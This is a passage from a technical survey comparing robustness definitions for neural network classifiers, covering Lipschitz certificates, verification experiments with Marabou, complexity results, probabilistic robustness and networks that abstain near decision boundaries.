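A slope bound also limits changes that make the label safer, such as a rise in the winner's score. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) leaves these changes out of its condition. Its classifier averages the class probabilities of an accurate but fragile network and a robust one, with a weight α of at least 1/2 on the robust one. At worst, the fragile network gives a rival a probability of 1, which subtracts 1 − α from the winner's lead in the average. The robust network makes up for this if it keeps the winner's probability at least (1 − α)/α above every rival's. With α = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25.

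To guarantee the lead, Bai and colleagues first assume a global Lipschitz constant for each class's probability, then show that a weaker condition is enough. Within distance ε of the input x, the top class's probability must not fall more than ε · L₁ below its value at x, and no other class's probability may rise more than ε · L₂ above its value there. Suppose the robust network gives the top class 0.90 and another class 0.05 at x, and ε · L₁ and ε · L₂ are both 0.2. The lead is then at least 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45 throughout the ball, which is above 0.25. The condition doesn't limit how far the top class's probability may rise or another class's may fall. Although L₁ and L₂ are called local Lipschitz constants, the limits don't shrink with distance, so the top class's probability may drop by the full 0.2 arbitrarily close to x.

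Even this condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because the change that lowers the winner's score most may not be the one that raises the rival's score most. The weakest condition that protects the label is that, at every image within ε of x, the winner's lead over each rival has fallen by less than its value at x. This is equivalent to saying that the label stays the same, since every lead is still positive. A stronger condition is useful only if it is easier to prove, compute or train for.

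### Four properties called robustness

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four definitions that different training methods imply. Each concerns all images y within ε of a given image x:

- Classification robustness: the true class has the highest score at y.
- Strong classification robustness: the network gives the true class a probability above a threshold η at y. They use η = 0.52.
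- Standard robustness: |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ δ, so the output changes by at most a fixed amount.
- Lipschitz robustness: |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ L · |y − x|, which is the fixed-centre condition with R = ε.

A network that mislabels x fails both tests of classification robustness but can pass the other two, which compare its outputs near x only with its output at x. Robust accuracy is the share of images with classification robustness.

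Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = ε · L, since |y − x| is at most ε. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is at least 0.5 and the outputs are probabilities, because no other class can match a true class that has more than half the total. With η = 0.35 the implication fails, because the true class could have 0.40 and another class 0.45. The reverse implication also fails, because a true class with 0.40 scores higher than two other classes with 0.30 each but is below a threshold of η = 0.52.

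There is no such implication between the two score conditions and the two label conditions. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 7 that a network recognizes with a probability of only 51%. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and makes 9 the top label, the label is wrong even though the output has barely changed. If the change instead raises the probability to 91%, the output changes a lot but the label stays correct. For an image that starts at 85%, the two kinds of condition usually agree, because only a large change in the output can flip the label.

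What connects them is the margin. Suppose that x has the correct label and that no score changes by more than δ within the ball. The winner can lose δ while a rival gains δ, so the label is safe if

margin > 2δ.

If the ℓ2 distance between the two lists of scores is at most δ, a margin above √2 · δ is enough to protect the label. Setting δ = ε · L gives the Lipschitz certificate.

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification properties. They argue that a jump in confidence from 51% to 91% is a fault that classification robustness doesn't rule out, and that an image close to a true class boundary should change label when it is altered slightly. The first argument matters if someone relies on the network's confidence. If only the label has consequences, classification robustness is the property that matters, and the other definitions are ways to achieve it.

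### Two scores that break the Lipschitz test

Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. The score √|x| at x = 0 is a counterexample. Within a distance of 0.01 it changes by at most √0.01 = 0.1, so it has standard robustness with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. But the ratio of the change to the distance is 10 at x = 0.01, 100 at x = 0.0001, and 1,000 at x = 0.000001. The ratio has no upper limit, so no L satisfies the Lipschitz inequality in any ball around 0. The label can still be safe. If the winner's lead is 1 − √|x|, it stays at 0.9 or more within a distance of 0.01, so the label does not change there.

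Casadio and colleagues use the same reasoning, shrinking the distance until any fixed L fails, to show that some models have standard robustness but no Lipschitz robustness for any L. This is true of functions in general but not of ReLU networks, which have finitely many linear pieces and so always have a finite Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network can still approximate √|x| so closely that this constant is too large to be useful.

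In the other example, the constant is finite but the certificate is still poor. Suppose a two-class classifier picks its label from the sign of the score 1 + 0.5 · sin(1000x). The slope is 500 · cos(1000x), so L = 500. At x = 0 the score is 1, so the certified radius is 1/500 = 0.002. But the score always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so no perturbation of any size can change the label.

A smaller ball doesn't help here, unlike in the ramp example, because the steep part is at x itself. However small R is, the ratio of change to distance approaches 500 close to 0. Counting only falls in the score doesn't help either, since the score falls just as steeply to the left of 0. Standard robustness is enough to show that the label is safe, because the score never moves by more than 0.5 from its value of 1 and so cannot reach zero.

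### An experiment with a verifier

Casadio and colleagues tested how the four properties relate in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on a set of German traffic signs, each with ten classes. For each dataset, they trained one network normally and three with an extra penalty, each for violating a different property: strong classification robustness, standard robustness or Lipschitz robustness. During training, a gradient-based search looked for violations within an ℓ∞ distance of ε = 0.1, which allows each pixel to change by about 25 brightness steps. The limits were δ = 10 and L = 10, for scores between −100 and 100.

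They then gave the networks to Marabou, a verifier that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region or to find a counterexample. To make verification feasible, they used networks with a single hidden layer of only 30 neurons. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images for which each property held, first for clothing and then for traffic signs.

| Trained for | Classification robustness | Standard robustness | Lipschitz robustness |
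|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Strong classification robustness | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Standard robustness | 2 / 3 | 65.8 / 24 | 0 / 0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34 / 4.5 | 100 / 97 | 0 / 0 |

Training for Lipschitz robustness did not achieve it on any image, but it produced far more standard robustness than training for standard robustness did. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one, but the limits they chose suggest a simpler explanation. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz condition allows the scores to change by at most 1 at the edge of the ball, while the standard condition allows 10. The Lipschitz penalty therefore enforced a limit at least ten times stricter than the standard test's, while the standard penalty enforced the test's own limit with no margin. The experiment did not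 include a network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1, which would show whether the proportional form of the Lipschitz condition matters or only its strictness.

The same limits explain why stable scores did not lead to stable labels. In ℓ∞, a score change of up to 10 is sure to preserve the label only if the margin is above 20. On the traffic signs, the Lipschitz-trained network kept score changes within 10 for 97% of images but provably kept the correct label for only 4.5%. Training for strong classification robustness hardly helped with labels either. This may be because the proof that it implies classification robustness assumes the outputs are probabilities. These networks left out the usual final step that turns scores into probabilities because Marabou could not handle it.

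The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret. Close to an image, a ReLU network is almost always linear, so with L = 10 in ℓ∞, the absolute slopes of each score over the 784 pixels of a clothing picture must add up to at most 10, an average of about 0.013 per pixel. This condition is strict, and a network with a true constant of 11 fails it just as one with a constant of 1,000 does. Casadio and colleagues also describe Lipschitz robustness as not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou, so some zeros may reflect the verifier's limits.

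By contrast, among images drawn at random from the balls, 100% satisfied the standard condition and more than 98% satisfied the strong classification condition. Random changes missed the worst case, as they did in the noise tests of Szegedy and colleagues, but random sampling would suit a condition that allows rare exceptions.

### A good target but a poor description

The Lipschitz condition with L = 10 gave the same result for a network with 1.5% classification robustness as for one with 34%. Reporting the smallest L that each network satisfies would be more informative than a pass or a fail. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) looked for such thresholds in networks that steer a drone. However, its local test replaced the Lipschitz inequality with a weaker one that is effectively standard robustness, and Marabou's limitations restricted the test to regions around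 the training points.

A Lipschitz condition can be a useful training target even if the network never satisfies it. The penalty still pushes the scores to change more slowly, and the table shows that this helped. In tests with attacks on larger networks of 100 hidden neurons, adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst altered images that a search can find, gave the best defence against violations of both standard and strong classification robustness, followed by Lipschitz training. But adversarial training reduced accuracy more. It reached 83.5% on unaltered traffic signs, compared with 93.1% for Lipschitz training.

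Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) write in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that adversarial training improves standard robustness but most verification work checks classification robustness, and that training for one need not produce the other.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, use the fixed-centre condition as a target in a different way. Their network maps each image to a point in a space with fewer dimensions, and the classifier picks the class of the nearest prototype, a typical example of its class. If the nearest correct prototype is 3 away and the nearest wrong one is 5 away, the label is safe while the point moves by less than 1, half the difference. Suppose the network stretches distances from the image x by at most a factor L, and the label is safe within ε of the mapped point. Then any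 image within ε/L of x lands within ε of that point, so the whole classifier is robust at x with radius ε/L. In this example ε = 1, so L = 2 gives a radius of 0.5.

To keep L small, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training image and penalize the network if it maps the noisy copy too far from the original. On handwritten digits, their classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under a gradient-based attack with ε = 0.20, while all the networks trained without the penalty lost nearly all their accuracy.

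They call this robustness empirical rather than certified because random copies cannot establish the Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose the network's output depends on only one direction among the 784 dimensions of a digit image, with a slope of 28. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so typically only about 1/√784 = 1/28 of its length lies along that direction. The constant estimated from random copies would therefore be about 1, but an attacker who knows the direction can exploit the full slope of 28.

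### How hard is it to check these properties?

A weaker property is not easier to verify in the worst case. Wurm proved that verifying classification robustness, standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness in ℓ∞ is co-NP-complete in each case for ReLU networks. A violation therefore always has a short proof, but nobody knows an efficient general method for confirming that there is no violation, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

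The short proof of a violation is a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Once we fix this list, the network is linear, and looking for a violation inside an ℓ∞ ball becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. To confirm robustness, a verifier may have to rule out every list. A layer of 30 neurons has up to 2³⁰ lists, about a billion, and a layer of 100 has up to about 10³⁰. All three properties are easy to check in a network whose neurons don't switch on and off. An ℓ2 ball has a curved surface that linear inequalities cannot describe, so Wurm's argument that violations have short proofs doesn't work there. He expects the problems to be even harder in ℓ2.

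Verifying a network or computing its Lipschitz constant can be hard even when the network is small or simple. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied networks with few inputs. A network with d inputs, n neurons per hidden layer and ℓ layers has at most about n^((ℓ−1)·d) linear pieces, so a program could in principle check them all. For ten inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, this bound is already about 10³⁰ pieces. They proved that, under a standard assumption about how hard logical puzzles are, this brute-force approach is essentially the best possible for both basic verification questions and computing the Lipschitz constant. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification remains co-NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide that feed their output back in as input a given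 number of times.

Convex networks, whose output can only curve upwards, are a partial exception. Froese and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for computing the Lipschitz constant of these networks in ℓ1 distance (the sum of absolute differences), but *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that the ℓ2 constant is still hard to compute.

These results are about exact answers in the worst case. A certificate can avoid the difficulty because it doesn't have to succeed on every image where the classifier is robust. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, Hein and Andriushchenko's slope bound adds up about a million terms, one for each pair of neurons, instead of going through 2¹⁰²⁴ lists, but the bound can be higher than the true slope. They warn that the computation grows rapidly with additional layers, so researchers usually estimate local constants in deep networks by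 searching for steep directions, which gives no guarantee.

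## Can the condition vary with distance or allow exceptions?

A Lipschitz condition lets the scores change at most in proportion to distance and allows no exceptions. We can relax either requirement. A limit that varies nonlinearly with distance still protects the label, provided that it holds for every altered image. A condition that may fail in a small share of cases describes resistance to random noise, but not to an attacker, who can search for the failures.

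### A separate limit for each distance

The modulus of continuity of a score function f gives, for each distance t, the largest output change between inputs at most t apart:

ω(t) = the largest |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs with |x − x′| ≤ t.

A Lipschitz condition is the special case ω(t) ≤ L · t. A Hölder condition is ω(t) ≤ C · t^α, where 0 < α ≤ 1. If α is below 1, the function may be infinitely steep in places, because t^α / t grows without limit as t approaches 0. Every continuous function on a closed and bounded region has a modulus that falls to zero as t does, even if the function satisfies neither condition. The examples in the table come from Dölz and colleagues.

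| Function | ω(0.0001) | ω(0.01) | ω(1) | Strongest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh x, from −100 to 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.92 | Lipschitz, L = 1 |
| √x, from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | Hölder, α = 1/2 |
| 1/(2 − ln x), from 0 to 1 | 0.089 | 0.15 | 0.5 | Neither |

The function tanh x, a rescaled sigmoid, rises from −1 to 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1. For two inputs 100 apart, this constant gives a bound of 100 on the change in output, but the actual change is always less than 2. The bound is therefore loose for distant inputs. With √x the difficulty is at short distances, because the slope grows without limit near 0 and no Lipschitz constant exists.

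The modulus gives a certificate in the same way as the Lipschitz constant. In ℓ2, the label is safe at every distance t for which √2 · ω(t) is below the margin. With a single score or lead, the √2 again drops out. The lead 1 − √|x| from the previous section had no Lipschitz certificate at x = 0, but its modulus is √t, so the label is safe at every distance below 1, which is exactly the distance at which the lead reaches zero. If we measure the modulus only from the fixed image x = 0, it also certifies the earlier score 1 + 0.5 · sin(1000x) at every distance from that image.

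These certificates need an upper bound on the modulus ω, which is no easier to find than a Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest value of ω(t)/t, so knowing ω(t) at every distance t would also give L.

### Estimating the curve from data

Dölz and colleagues estimate the modulus from below with a discrete modulus of continuity, which compares only the inputs in a dataset. The algorithm starts with a grid of distances (10,000 in their experiments) and records a zero for each. For each pair of data points, it computes the distance between the two inputs and the distance between the two outputs. At every grid distance at least as large as the input distance, it replaces the recorded value with the output distance if the output distance is larger. The method does not require access to the network's weights.

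The number of pairs grows with the square of the dataset's size. The 70,000 images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, form about 2.4 billion pairs. For larger datasets, Dölz and colleagues shuffle the data, split it into batches and compare only images in the same batch. With 1.55 million ImageNet photographs and batches of 1,000, this covers about one pair in 1,550, and leaving out the other pairs can only lower the curve.

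They prove that the estimate is good if the samples are dense enough. Suppose that every point of the input space lies within r/2 of a sample. Then, for every t ≥ r,

0 ≤ ω(t) − discrete value at t ≤ 3 · ω(r).

The 3 comes from three additions of at most ω(r) each. If two points are at most t − r apart, the samples nearest to them are at most t apart, so the outputs at those samples differ by no more than the discrete value. Moving from each point to its nearest sample adds at most ω(r), which accounts for two of the additions. The third covers the remaining distance between t − r and t.

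A second theorem concerns the largest value of ω(t)/ρ(t) for a chosen increasing function ρ. With ρ(t) = t, this is the Lipschitz constant L, but the error bound then contains the term 4 · ω(r)/s, where s is the smallest distance between two samples. Since s cannot exceed r, this term is about 4L or more for dense samples, while the error itself can never exceed L. The theorem therefore does not show that the Lipschitz estimate converges, though it is useful for some weaker measures of Hölder type. The estimate can still be close in practice. For a network with a single linear layer trained on the California housing data, it was 1.11 and the exact constant was 1.12.

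### Why labels produce a step

For classification, Dölz and colleagues compare the network's curve with the curve of the labels. They one-hot encode each label as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. With three classes, "cat" is (1, 0, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1, 0). Any two different labels are √(1² + 1²) = √2 apart. The discrete modulus of the labels is therefore zero until t reaches t′, the smallest distance between two differently labelled images, and √2 from there on. A single pair of near-duplicates with different labels moves t′ almost to zero.

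Dölz and colleagues treat the step as the ideal for a network: almost no change below t′ and a change of √2 from t′ onward. A network can match this step on the data points but not between them. Let x and x′ be the closest differently labelled pair, and suppose that the network outputs exactly the right lists for both. The output must change by √2 along the straight line between them, so it changes by at least √2/2 ≈ 0.71 on one half of the line. The true modulus at t′/2 is therefore at least 0.71, while the ideal curve is zero there.

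### Three datasets and a copying error

The score for how well the curves agree is 1 for identical curves and 0 for a network whose output never changes. The datasets included MNIST and Iris, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Each row covers three trained networks of different widths, and the accuracies come from the paper's appendix.

| Layers | Agreement, Iris | Agreement, MNIST | Accuracy, Iris (training / test) | Accuracy, MNIST (training / test) |
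|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.95 | ≥ 96% / 100% | ≥ 96% / 100% |
| 5 | about 0 | about 0 | ≥ 80% / 33% | ≥ 80% / 33% |
| 20 | 0.003 to 0.04 | 0.54 to 0.86 | 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% |

Before training, the three-layer networks scored about 0.01 to 0.02, so the curve clearly reflects their training. Dölz and colleagues also describe the three depths as well-fitting, overfitting and underfitting networks, and say the curve can be used to distinguish them. The accuracies reported for MNIST do not support this, because they are identical to those for Iris. A network that always gives the same answer is right a third of the time on Iris, which has three equally common species, but only about a tenth of the time on MNIST, which has ten digits. A perfect result on 10,000 test digits is also implausible for small networks with 96% accuracy in training. The Iris figures were probably copied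 by mistake.

On Iris, two of the five-layer networks had a constant output, which cannot give 80% accuracy on three species. Because each kind of fit was tested at a different network depth, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of fit from the effect of depth.

Dölz and colleagues tested AlexNet on ImageNet with batches of 10, 100 and 1,000. The Lipschitz estimates were 0.0077, 0.0106 and 0.0106, and the largest batches took more than seven hours.

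If 0.0106 were the true constant, a photograph with a margin of 1 would have a certified radius of 1/(√2 × 0.0106) ≈ 67. But Szegedy and colleagues changed AlexNet's labels with typical changes of 0.0065 per pixel value, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 2.5 for a 224 × 224 image. The two groups may have scaled the pixels differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 27-fold difference between the distances.

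We should expect this gap because adversarial examples lie between the samples, and the convergence theorem would require samples there too. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, images made only of black and white pixels, and any two of them are at least 1 apart in ℓ2. To bring every point within a distance below 0.5 of a sample, we would need a separate sample for each of these images. The discrete modulus can reveal a steep change between two real images, but a low curve is not evidence that attacks will fail.

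### Allowing a share of exceptions

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, keep the straight-line limit but let some pairs break it. They draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the distribution of real inputs and require

Pr( |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|, given |x − x′| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − q,

where q is the tolerated share of exceptions. They object that robustness at chosen points gives no guarantee for other inputs, and that robustness everywhere is so strict that most real networks would fail. Their condition covers the whole distribution but ignores pairs that hardly ever occur.

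Mangal and colleagues propose checking the condition by joining two copies of the network, so that one input to the joint network is a pair of inputs to the original. A program works backwards from violations of the condition to find a set of regions that contains every violating pair. The regions also contain pairs that satisfy the condition, so the program samples from them to estimate the probability of a violation. The researchers were still implementing the method when they wrote the paper, and they reported no experiments.

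The condition is awkward for photographs because two independently drawn photographs are almost never within 8/255 of each other, and the few pairs that are will mostly be near-duplicates. It covers slightly altered copies of a photograph only if the chosen distribution produces them.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, avoid this by starting from one image and altering it at random. A classifier is probabilistically robust at an image if it gives the true label to at least a fraction 1 − q of the images within distance ε. This condition involves only labels, not slopes. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits an earlier version to Webb and colleagues (2018), who measured the probability that a random change causes a misclassification. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for probabilistic robustness.

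Robey and colleagues also designed a training method for this goal. It draws random changes to each training image and reduces the average loss over the worst share q of them. They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered images | Random changes, average | Correct for at least 99% of random changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
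| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Their network is the best of the three against random changes and the worst against an attack. (The adversarial training here uses projected gradient descent, a common search method.)

### Rare exceptions within everyone's reach

Suppose, for example, that inputs are numbers on a long line and a classifier answers "cat" everywhere except in thin stripes, where it answers "dog". The stripes are 0.00005 wide and their centres are 0.1 apart, so they cover 0.05% of the line. If we choose a random point and then a second random point within 0.05 of it, their labels differ only if exactly one is in a stripe. This happens at most 0.1% of the time, so at least 99.9% of close pairs agree. But every point is within 0.05 of a stripe, so an attacker who can move an input by up to 0.05 can change the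 label at every point. If the score is constant outside the stripes and drops below zero inside them, at least 99.9% of close pairs also satisfy the Lipschitz inequality for any L.

For images, one flat boundary is enough, without any stripes. As we saw with random noise on digits, a random change moves an image very little in any one direction. A random change drawn from an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image more than 0.028 towards a given flat boundary only once in 1,000 times. If every test image were 0.028 from such a boundary, the classifier would keep its label for 99.9% of random changes at every image, but an attacker could flip every label with about an eighteenth of the allowed distance. Tolerating only one exception in a million hardly helps, because the boundary can still be as close as 0.043.

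The same geometry underlies the main theoretical result of Robey and colleagues. They consider two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread in every direction, and ask how much accuracy a classifier loses by being robust. For full robustness in ℓ2, the loss remains however large the number of dimensions d is. For probabilistic robustness with any fixed q above zero, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. They conclude that worst-case training is too conservative because it must account for a small set of rare events.

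Suppose the clouds in their model are equally common, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and centres 2 away from the boundary, and let ε be 1. The same classifier is then best for ordinary accuracy, probabilistic robustness and full robustness. In 3,072 dimensions, it mislabels 2.3% of inputs, fails probabilistic robustness with q = 0.001 on 2.6%, and fails full robustness on 15.9%. Probabilistic robustness is easy to achieve here because it requires little more than ordinary accuracy.

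Robey and colleagues also show that probabilistic robustness can require fewer training examples than full robustness. They construct a learning problem in which the number of examples needed for full robustness grows without limit as q gets smaller, while a fixed number is enough for probabilistic robustness. They do not show that image classification is such a problem.

### When the average is what matters

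The examples above assume an attacker. Mangal and colleagues say their condition is for settings without one, where a failure at a very unlikely input may be acceptable. When nobody chooses the noise, as with noise in a camera's sensor, the expected number of errors depends on how often harmful noise occurs, so a worst case that never occurs adds no errors. By this standard, adversarial training is a poor choice in the experiment above, because it lowered average accuracy under random changes from 91.3% to 84.2%.

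The reply is correct for random faults, but the exceptions must still be rare enough for the application. A camera taking 30 pictures a second, with independent noise and an error rate of 0.1%, produces an error about every 33 seconds.

The answer also depends on which noise we assume. Robey and colleagues use uniform noise, which does not resemble fog or camera shake. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) covers the case where the distribution of the changes is unknown, and suggests that probabilistic robustness may be more relevant in practice than worst-case robustness. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) treat the network as a black box and estimate a high-probability upper bound on its mean squared error for a given amount of input noise.

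A threshold on each image is also different from an average. Suppose one classifier fails on 1% of random changes to every image, and another fails on every change to 1% of images and never on the rest. Both have an average error rate of 1%. If we tolerate failures on up to 0.5% of changes per image, the first classifier is probabilistically robust on no images and the second on 99%. The average is the better measure for counting errors from random faults. The threshold shows whether the errors are concentrated on a few images.

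### Exceptions in the true labels

Probabilistic Lipschitzness is an assumption about the true labels, unlike the similar-sounding condition of Mangal and colleagues. Ruth Urner and Shai Ben-David developed it to explain why learning is easier on some data than on others. If each input has one definite label, let φ(λ) be the share of inputs that have a positive probability of a differently labelled input lying within distance λ. The assumption is that φ(λ) is small when λ is small. A strict Lipschitz condition on the labels would require an empty gap between the classes, as in the earlier example of cats and ships, whereas probabilistic Lipschitzness allows some inputs in the gap.

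For example, inputs might lie between 0 and 1, with the label changing at 0.5. If they are evenly spread, φ(λ) = 2λ, so 20% of them are within 0.1 of the other class. If they instead form two clear clusters, thinning out towards the middle with density 12(x − 0.5)², then φ(λ) = 8λ³, and only 0.8% are that close.

The benefit is easiest to see with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. If the input space is divided into boxes with diagonal λ and every box contains a training example, then each new input has a training example within distance λ. The closest example has the wrong label for at most a fraction φ(λ) of inputs. In d dimensions, this takes about (√d/λ)^d boxes. With λ = 0.1, that is 200 boxes in two dimensions but more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ for MNIST, so the guarantee is of no practical use for raw pixels.

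Clusters can also reduce the number of labels needed. *PLAL* (Urner, Wulff and Ben-David, 2013) gives a procedure that obtains labels for some examples and fills in the rest. It proves that, for several common learning methods, the procedure needs fewer labels than any learner that cannot choose which examples to have labelled. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) shows that a learner can benefit from this kind of smoothness without knowing its constants in advance.

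None of these conditions restricts a trained network. Its decision boundary can pass close to a photograph of a cat even if every photograph of a dog is far away. The terminology can be confusing because *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) also uses "probabilistic Lipschitzness" for a property of the model.

### Counting data instead of measuring distance

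Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, argue that distance is the wrong scale for nearest-neighbour methods. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has the label 1 instead of 0, and let μ(x, x′) be the share of all data that is closer to x than x′ is. Their condition is

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L · μ(x, x′)^α for all x and x′.

This is because the classifier takes a majority vote among the k closest of n training examples, which lie in a ball containing about k/n of the data. Where data are sparse the ball is wide, but its width does no harm unless η changes inside it. Squaring every distance would leave each input with the same neighbours, so the classifier would give the same answers. The condition would also stay the same, but a Lipschitz constant would change.

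With this condition, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta bound how fast errors fall as the training set grows. They also assume that the share of ambiguous inputs, those with η within t of 1/2, is at most C · t^β. With a suitable k, the classifier's error rate then exceeds the best possible classifier's by at most a constant times n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+1)). For α = β = 1 this bound is proportional to n^(−2/3), so a thousand times as much data reduces it a hundredfold.

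The older theory required η to satisfy a Hölder condition and the data density never to fall below some positive level. This excludes the normal distribution, whose density approaches zero in both directions. *Nonparametric adaptive active learning under local smoothness condition* (Ndjia Njike and Siebert, 2021) gives an example with normally distributed inputs that satisfies the new condition, though not with the stated constant of 1. *K-NN active learning under local smoothness assumption* (Ndjia Njike and Siebert, 2020) shows that a learner can need fewer labels if it chooses which inputs to label. In two dimensions, with a Lipschitz η and β = 1, reducing the excess error by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many labels if the learner doesn't choose the inputs, and roughly 1,000 times as many if it does.

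Measuring by mass doesn't remove the difficulty of high dimensions. If η is Lipschitz in d dimensions and the data are spread fairly evenly, α is only 1/d. For CIFAR-10 and β = 1, the rate becomes n^(−1/1,537), so halving the bound on excess error would take 2¹⁵³⁷ times as much data.

*Functions with average smoothness* keeps ordinary distance but replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average of the local slopes at all points. This average can be far below the maximum, which gives tighter bounds on the error for new inputs. But a function with a low average slope can still be very steep near a particular photograph.

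## Must every pair of labels be kept apart?

Under robustness at a point, every change of label is equally bad. A classifier that uses more than one label cannot be robust in this sense at every input. It can come close by leaving inputs near a boundary unlabeled, and it can leave fewer unlabeled if some labels are allowed to border each other directly.

### No classifier is robust everywhere

When a cat image is blended into a ship image, the label has to change somewhere along the way. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) give an example where each input is a single number. They fitted a linear classifier to 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with one label and 0.7 and 1 with another, and it switches labels at about 0.6946. The classifier is robust at 0.7 for any ε below 0.0054, but at 0.6946 it is not robust for any ε, however small. They prove that every classifier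 with at least two labels and real-valued inputs has a point where it is not robust for any ε. If inputs change in steps, as the brightness values in an image file do, there is still a point where the classifier is not robust for any ε of at least one step.

A certificate for a photograph covers only the inputs around that photograph, so a boundary elsewhere does not affect it. Izza and Marques-Silva's proof therefore does not support their conclusion that testing robustness at sampled images is misguided and that certification is futile. But no classifier can be guaranteed to be robust at a fixed radius on every input it will ever receive.

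### An extra output for "don't know"

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes a similar guarantee possible by adding a "don't know" output. A classifier is globally robust with radius ε if, for every two inputs at most ε apart, it gives both the same label or rejects at least one. A band of rejected inputs therefore separates any two regions with different labels. A classifier that rejects everything also satisfies the definition, so the aim is to reject only inputs that don't resemble real data.

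The network decides whether to abstain by computing one more score. Let j be the class with the highest score at x, and let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of class i's score. Then

abstain score = the largest value of fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε over all classes i other than j.

If this is the highest score of all, the network abstains. Suppose "cat" wins with a score of 6.0:

| Class | Score | K | Score + (K + K of cat) · ε, for ε = 0.3 | The same, for ε = 0.5 |
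|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6.0 | 1 | | |
| Dog | 4.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Ship | 4.0 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

For ε = 0.3 the abstain score is 5.5, so the network answers "cat". For ε = 0.5 it is 6.5, so the network abstains. "Ship" sets the limit, even though "dog" has the second-highest score, because the score for "ship" can rise faster.

To see that the answer "cat" is safe for ε = 0.3, take any altered image x′ within that distance. The score for "cat" is still at least 6.0 − 0.3 = 5.7, while "dog" has at most 4.8 and "ship" at most 5.2. In general, if the network does not abstain, then for every rival i

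fᵢ(x′) ≤ fᵢ(x) + Kᵢ · ε ≤ abstain score − Kⱼ · ε < fⱼ(x) − Kⱼ · ε ≤ fⱼ(x′).

The class with the highest score at x therefore also has the highest score at x′. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two scores. If that bound were 3 for "cat" and "ship", the network could output "cat" for ε = 0.5 too.

A network is globally robust with radius ε if it computes the abstain score with ε/2. If two inputs at most ε apart both receive a label, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each. The network is robust at both inputs, so the halfway point has the same label as each of them, and the two labels are therefore the same.

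The guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from causing a rejection. In the example with ε = 0.3, "cat" leads "ship" by 2.0, and the network answers only if the lead is more than 1.5. A change of 0.3 could reduce the lead to 0.5, and the network would then reject the altered image. To guarantee that the network accepts every copy altered by up to 0.3, the lead at the original would have to be more than 3.0, twice the threshold.

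### How many images the network rejects

Leino and colleagues train the network with "don't know" as an extra class that is never the correct answer, which penalizes wrong labels and also correct labels that lack a certificate. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, their network classified 77.0% of test images correctly when it was not allowed to abstain. Under attack it classified 69.2% correctly, but it could certify only 58.4%, so it may have rejected up to about 11% of the images unnecessarily.

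Part of the reason is a loose Lipschitz bound. The layer product for this network was 15.8, while the steepest change a search found was 11.0. Leino and colleagues estimate that a bound of 11.0 would have raised certified robust accuracy to 64%. Newer networks, such as Hu and colleagues' network, certify far more images at this radius.

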